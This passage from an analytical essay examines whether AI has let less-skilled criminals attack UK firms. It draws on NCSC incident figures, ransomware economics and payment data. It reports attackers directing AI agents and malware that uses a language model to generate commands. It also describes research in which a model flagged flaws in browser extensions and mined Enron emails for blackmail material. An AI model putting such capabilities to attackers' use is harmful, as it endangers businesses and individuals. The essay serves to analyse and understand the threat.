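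The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly used cheap models, and open models were still far behind the best closed ones at writing exploits that summer, which is another reason to expect few AI-written exploits in those attacks. Criminals may have stuck to passwords because their models could not do much more, or because passwords were enough. The NCSC's findings don't show which. They also cover only attacks that someone noticed and linked to AI, and noisy attacks with ARTEX are much easier to notice than one carefully written exploit.

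### The NCSC's annual review

Three weeks before the November guidance, the NCSC reported in its annual review that AI had not enabled a new class of attack. According to ITPro, the review covers the year to 31 August 2026, so it ends just before the rise that the guidance describes. It can't be treated as an assessment of ARTEX, because criminals had had the software for barely a month by then. But Microsoft reached the same conclusion about ARTEX in November, finding that it used existing techniques and tools.

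In the review, the NCSC described AI as making attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale". Only ease has much to do with skill, and Horne put more weight on scale. He said weaknesses people had "tolerated for far too long" could now be exploited at a scale once unimaginable, though AI had not invented new ways to attack, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. In April he had warned more directly about less-skilled attackers.

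Most of the NCSC's examples of AI in use involved states. Russian attackers had been adapting open-source models to their own intelligence needs instead of building models from scratch, and the agency judged China best placed to use AI against critical services. Ukrainian authorities had found malware, linked to a Russian group, that used a language model to write its commands during the attack. These groups already employed experts, so their use of AI is weak evidence that other attackers can do without them.

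### Why incident totals do not measure skill

Counting serious incidents might be one way to test the ministers' argument. If AI had let many more people mount serious attacks, the number should have risen in 2026, but the NCSC's figures fell sharply.

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
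| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Between 2025 and 2026, reports rose by 6 per cent, while nationally significant incidents fell by 61 per cent. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), and the 2026 figures from techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* and ITPro. Neither techUK nor ITPro explains the fall or mentions a change in how the NCSC counts incidents.

The fall in nationally significant incidents from 204 to 80 a year could plausibly reflect a change in counting. In April 2026, The Record reported that the NCSC was handling four such incidents a week. That rate matches the previous year's 204, but 80 a year is only about one and a half a week. Either the agency was still quoting its old figure in April, or incidents became much rarer over the summer, or the agency later classified them more strictly. Until the NCSC says which happened, the fall is poor evidence that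 Britain became safer or that the ministers were wrong.

Horne said in his RUSI lecture that there were more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. This figure does not settle the matter, because most of those incidents cannot have been nationally significant if there were only 80 nationally significant incidents in a similar period.

Even a consistent count would not show how skilled the attackers were, because the NCSC sorts incidents into six levels by severity (Natilik, *NCSC Reports 130% Surge in Nationally Significant Cyber Incidents*, 2025). An incident is "highly significant" if it could seriously affect essential services, according to Security on Screen. A teenager who guesses the password to a hospital's main system could therefore cause a more serious incident than an intelligence service that secretly reads a small company's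 email for a year.

The totals also count incidents rather than attackers, so a hundred incidents could come from one skilled group with good agents or from a hundred beginners who each succeeded once. What counts as one incident is also unclear. The ConnectWise attack was a single operation, but hundreds of organisations had an intruder in their systems and each could have reported it.

Investigators can't easily make up for this by examining victims' computers. According to Check Point, commands that an AI runs look like the work of a skilled human. A company might recognise an AI agent by its speed and number of requests, but these wouldn't show whether the person who started it was an expert. The 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations that began in one of four familiar ways don't show this either, because beginners and experts use all four.

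The best evidence about attackers' skill has come from servers or files they left unprotected, from which Gambit, CrowdStrike and Check Point learned how the attackers had directed their AI agents. Check Point noted that every operation in its spring report was discovered through attackers' errors or monitoring by AI companies, and none through the victims' defences. Attackers who protect their servers and run models on their own computers are therefore largely missing from the record, and they are probably more skilled than the ones who got caught.

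Prosecutions could supply some of the missing information, as they did in the Transport for London case. If the seven South Korean suspects go on trial, the evidence may show whether any of them could have broken into a company before July 2026.

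## Which companies become worth attacking

Kendall and Jarvis predicted that criminals would target companies of every size because "attackers go where defences are weakest". But criminals who want money also have to make a profit, and many weakly defended companies would not yield enough to justify the effort of attacking them. AI could change this by making attacks cheaper, even if it created no new criminals. Kendall's department seems to have read the letter roughly this way. In its May newsletter, DSIT (2026) summarised the ministers as warning that AI was making attacks "faster, cheaper and easier to scale", and did not mention highly skilled criminals.

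### Why many weak targets escape

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why so few internet users come to harm. Most people chose poor passwords, reused them or ignored updates, yet fewer than 5 per cent had an account hijacked in a year. If people were only as safe as their weakest defence, criminals should have robbed nearly everyone.

Their answer was that someone who attacks many people pays for every attempt but earns only from those that work. Take people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose that 1 per cent of people do this, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 per cent of them and the bank username for 1 per cent of those. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people tried. If a hundred criminals try this, they reach the same few accounts and have to share the money. Criminals can't make a living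 from even this terrible password, because they can't tell who uses it without paying to find out.

Florêncio and Herley modelled attacks on consumers and left out companies. Companies are easier to choose between because access brokers can look up a firm's size in business records, but an attacker still has to find the firms that are both vulnerable and able to pay. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) calculates how hard this can be. If one potential victim in 10,000 would be profitable, and one attack in 20 has to make a profit, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest. For comparison, by Herley's figures, a mammogram is positive only about 14 times as often in women who have cancer as in women who don't.

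### Tailored attacks on small victims

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models would remove much of this protection. Until then, they wrote, attackers had to choose between spending weeks on one bank and launching the same crude attack on a million people. A model could study each of those people individually without taking up anyone's time.

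Researchers tested the idea on 200 little-used extensions for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Experts rarely check such software, since a flaw in it would expose so few people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported possible flaws in 54 of the extensions. They confirmed 19, three of them serious. In another test, they gave a model the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and it found that one man was having an affair. Ordinary ransomware would have locked those emails without searching them for blackmail material, which was worth more to an attacker.

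Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of these attacks were still too expensive. Checking the extensions cost $270, probably more than a criminal could earn from three flaws in obscure software, and searching all the Enron emails for blackmail material would have cost several thousand dollars. They expected prices to fall, noting that GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 and cost a hundredth as much. The models of 2025 also couldn't write working exploits for the extensions, but a year later Mythos was writing exploits for much harder targets.

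The ministers had in mind a technically capable criminal group with limited money and time, so their argument does not depend on AI helping beginners.

### When an attack pays

Whether an attack is worth attempting depends on four quantities:

- C, the cost of one attempt
- p, the chance that an attempt succeeds
- G, the average amount a successful break-in brings in, counting victims who refuse to pay as zero
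- M, the cost of collecting the money after a successful break-in

On average, an attempt earns p × (G − M) and costs C, so it is profitable when G is greater than C/p + M. The figures in the table are invented.

| Invented figures | Expert working by hand | Cheap AI attempts | Cheap AI attempts, costly collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (C) | £5,000 | £150 | £150 |
| Chance of success (p) | 5% | 2% | 2% |
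| Cost of attempts per success (C/p) | £100,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Cost of collecting (M) | £2,000 | £2,000 | £50,000 |
| G must exceed | £102,000 | £9,500 | £57,500 |

In this example, AI is less than half as likely to succeed as the expert, yet the threshold falls by more than 90 per cent. AI doesn't have to match an expert to make small companies worth attacking, as long as failed attempts are cheap. A cost of £150 per attempt is plausible, since the newest model's typical run on AISI's hardest network cost about that much. But nobody knows how likely such an attempt is to succeed against a real company.

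Cheaper attempts also make it easier to choose victims. If each success brings in £100,000 after collection costs, an attacker who spends £5,000 an attempt breaks even when one in 20 succeeds, as in Herley's example. At £150 an attempt, one in 667 is enough. The attacker then needs a sign that is only 15 times as common among profitable victims as among the rest, instead of 500 times, and a test about as accurate as a mammogram would almost meet that standard.

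However, if collecting the money costs £50,000, further savings on the attack make little difference. Cutting the cost of an attempt from £150 to £15 would lower the threshold only from £57,500 to £50,750. Halving the cost of collection instead would lower it to £32,500.

The ransom has to be much larger than G because most victims don't pay. If one in four pays, ransoms must average £38,000 to give a G of £9,500, or £230,000 to give £57,500. Many small firms could not afford £230,000.

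Even a profitable victim may not be worth a gang's time. Florêncio and Herley note that criminals ignore some workable attacks because they have better ones. Cl0p, which already seemed to have more victims than it could handle, had little reason to pursue a plumber for £10,000. A beginner with no better target might do it. So beginners could be more of a threat to small firms than to large ones, even if experts carry out most of the serious attacks.

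### What stays expensive

Of the jobs involved in collecting a ransom, negotiation looks the easiest to automate. A model can write fluently to many victims at once and use their stolen financial records to estimate what they can afford.

Even so, some of the largest payments in the spring of 2026 went to criminals who did a lot of work by hand. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, recorded an average payment of $1.88 million for the second quarter, but a median of $150,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes much of the difference to Silent Ransom, a group that stole files from law firms. Its members phoned employees, posing as IT support, and sometimes walked into the offices.

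Victims also have to believe that paying will help, and a model can't give a new gang a record of keeping its promises. Some established gangs have broken theirs. When police took down LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Among Coveware's clients whose attackers had stolen data without locking any files, only 15 per cent were paying by the second quarter of 2026.

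Yet gangs are moving towards this kind of attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), the two most active gangs, Qilin and The Gentlemen, have both carried out attacks without encryption, which is faster and lets one group hit many victims. These attacks cost less to attempt, but fewer victims pay. If 15 per cent of victims paid, a G of £9,500 would require an average ransom of about £63,000.

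Figures for 2025 also suggest that more attacks don't bring in proportionately more money. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found that ransomware incidents rose by 50 per cent while the number of payments stayed roughly flat, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. The share of victims who paid fell from 62.8 to 28 per cent. These findings are not quite consistent, because that fall implies about a third fewer payments, but either way the additional attacks earned little. The consultancy S-RM found a similar 2025 rate of 24 per cent among the incidents it handled, but that was up from 14 per cent, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026).

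Reliable partners have not become cheap either. The founder of The Gentlemen apparently used to run one of Qilin's best teams of affiliates, and left after a dispute over an unpaid share. He then lured former colleagues away by offering them 90 per cent of each ransom, instead of the usual 70 to 80 per cent. If AI agents could replace good affiliates, a gang would have no reason to outbid its rivals for them. But the offer might also mean that ransomware itself has lost value, perhaps because AI can now write it.

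Prices for access to companies' networks have moved similarly. Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026) reports that basic access cost about $1,427 on average in early 2023 and less than $500 by the third quarter of 2026. Administrator logins, which give control of a company's Windows network, averaged about $8,000. Since police seized several of the forums where brokers advertised, the expensive deals have increasingly taken place in private, between people who already know each other. A newcomer with an AI agent can afford basic access but may never hear about the expensive deals. The fall in price can't all be due to AI, because the starting price predates capable agents and police action also changed the market.

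However, there is some evidence that criminals can operate without a gang. "Lone Wolf", Coveware's label for extortionists who don't belong to a known group, was the largest category in its second-quarter cases, at 17 per cent. Coveware doesn't attribute this to AI.

AI does even less to help with laundering. Herley argued in 2014 that the real limit on stealing from bank accounts was the supply of "money mules", people who pass stolen money through their own accounts and can be used only once or twice before banks notice. Cryptocurrency spared extortionists much of this trouble, but they still need launderers. Chainalysis thinks international action against launderers was one reason ransomware income stopped growing. The ARTEX operator never reached the laundering stage, because the money his agents reported stealing never arrived in his wallet.

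Attackers also risk arrest. In September 2026 Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old whom they linked to the group ShinyHunters, and authorities reportedly detained another suspected member in Jordan, who was said to be cooperating with the Americans. Spanish and German police also shut down the ransomware operation KillSec and arrested three people, one of them a 16-year-old. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) describes all three cases.

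Cheap attacks could make this risk more important, because even failed attempts can leave evidence. Suppose a criminal wants £100 for the added risk of each attempt. This would add £5,000 to the threshold at a 2 per cent success rate, compared with £2,000 for the expert who succeeds 5 per cent of the time. It would add almost nothing for criminals in countries that tolerate them.

### Attacks on small and large firms

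Figures up to mid-2026 show no shift towards smaller firms. The best British evidence is the UK government's survey, which uses a random sample and includes the smallest businesses. Its interviews ran from August to December 2025, so it covers only the period before the letter.

| Share of UK businesses, 2025/26 survey | Micro (under 10 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
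|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Any cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
| Ransomware attack | 1% | – | 3% | 7% |

Criminals were therefore already attacking ordinary companies of every size. Most of these attacks were phishing, which takes almost no extra work to send to one more company. Ransomware, which takes more work per victim, was about seven times as common among large firms as among the smallest. Small firms may also miss more attacks, according to the survey, but a ransom demand would be hard to overlook.

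Attacks on large firms had also become less common. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), 74 per cent of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 69 per cent a year later. The share reporting a cyber crime other than phishing fell from 15 to 6 per cent. The gap with smaller firms narrowed only because large firms reported less crime. The later survey included only 155 large businesses, so the 6 per cent represents about nine of them.

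The survey also gives a rough idea of what small victims are worth to attackers. Among businesses that suffered a cyber crime other than phishing, nine in ten put the cost at £5,000 or less. Florêncio and Herley assume that a thief usually gains no more than the victim loses. If so, most of these crimes earned less than the £9,500 that even the cheap AI attacks in the example would need to earn. But criminals need to profit only on average, and a few large ransoms could make up for many small ones. The survey captures such rare, very expensive cases poorly.

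The median victim in Coveware's cases had 750 employees in the second quarter of 2026, 50 per cent more than in the first. Companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent, according to Coveware's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026). Firms with 11 to 100 employees made up 18 per cent, and the smallest firms about 5 per cent. Tiny firms rarely hire an extortion specialist, so these shares understate how often criminals attack them. This undercount has less effect on the trend towards larger victims, unless Coveware's clientele changed between the two quarters.

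Medium-sized firms were profitable targets before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. In the summer of 2025, the Akira gang used a single vulnerability to attack record numbers of them. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes this approach as cheap for the attackers, who demand less than average but are paid more often. Coveware finds that smaller companies are more likely to be attacked through unpatched vulnerabilities and remote access, while criminals more often deceive the staff of large ones. Better AI for finding and exploiting flaws would therefore threaten smaller companies most, as the ministers feared.

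The ministers' remark that attackers go where defences are weakest explains only part of how criminals choose. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of ransomware victims, 34 per cent of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46 per cent of those with 3,001 to 5,000. The attackers therefore succeeded 66 per cent of the time at the smaller organisations and 54 per cent at the larger ones. If both attacks cost the same, the smaller organisation is the better target only if a successful attack there yields more than four-fifths as much money, which is unlikely when the other organisation is more than ten times its size.

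More recent figures show a rise in attacks but don't divide the victims by size. Help Net Security reported that ransomware gangs named a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026. The number of active groups rose from 91 to 117, and the ten largest groups' share of victims had fallen from 71 per cent in the first quarter to 49 per cent. These changes fit with AI helping newcomers, but new groups aren't always made up of new attackers, as The Gentlemen show.

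The totals are also based on criminals' own claims. The research company Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks in the same quarter, and victims had confirmed 247 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) suggests AI as a possible cause of the rise, while Nord Security thinks gangs were recovering from earlier police action. If the government's next survey follows the same timetable, its interviews will cover the autumn of 2026, when the NCSC saw attacks by AI agents increase.
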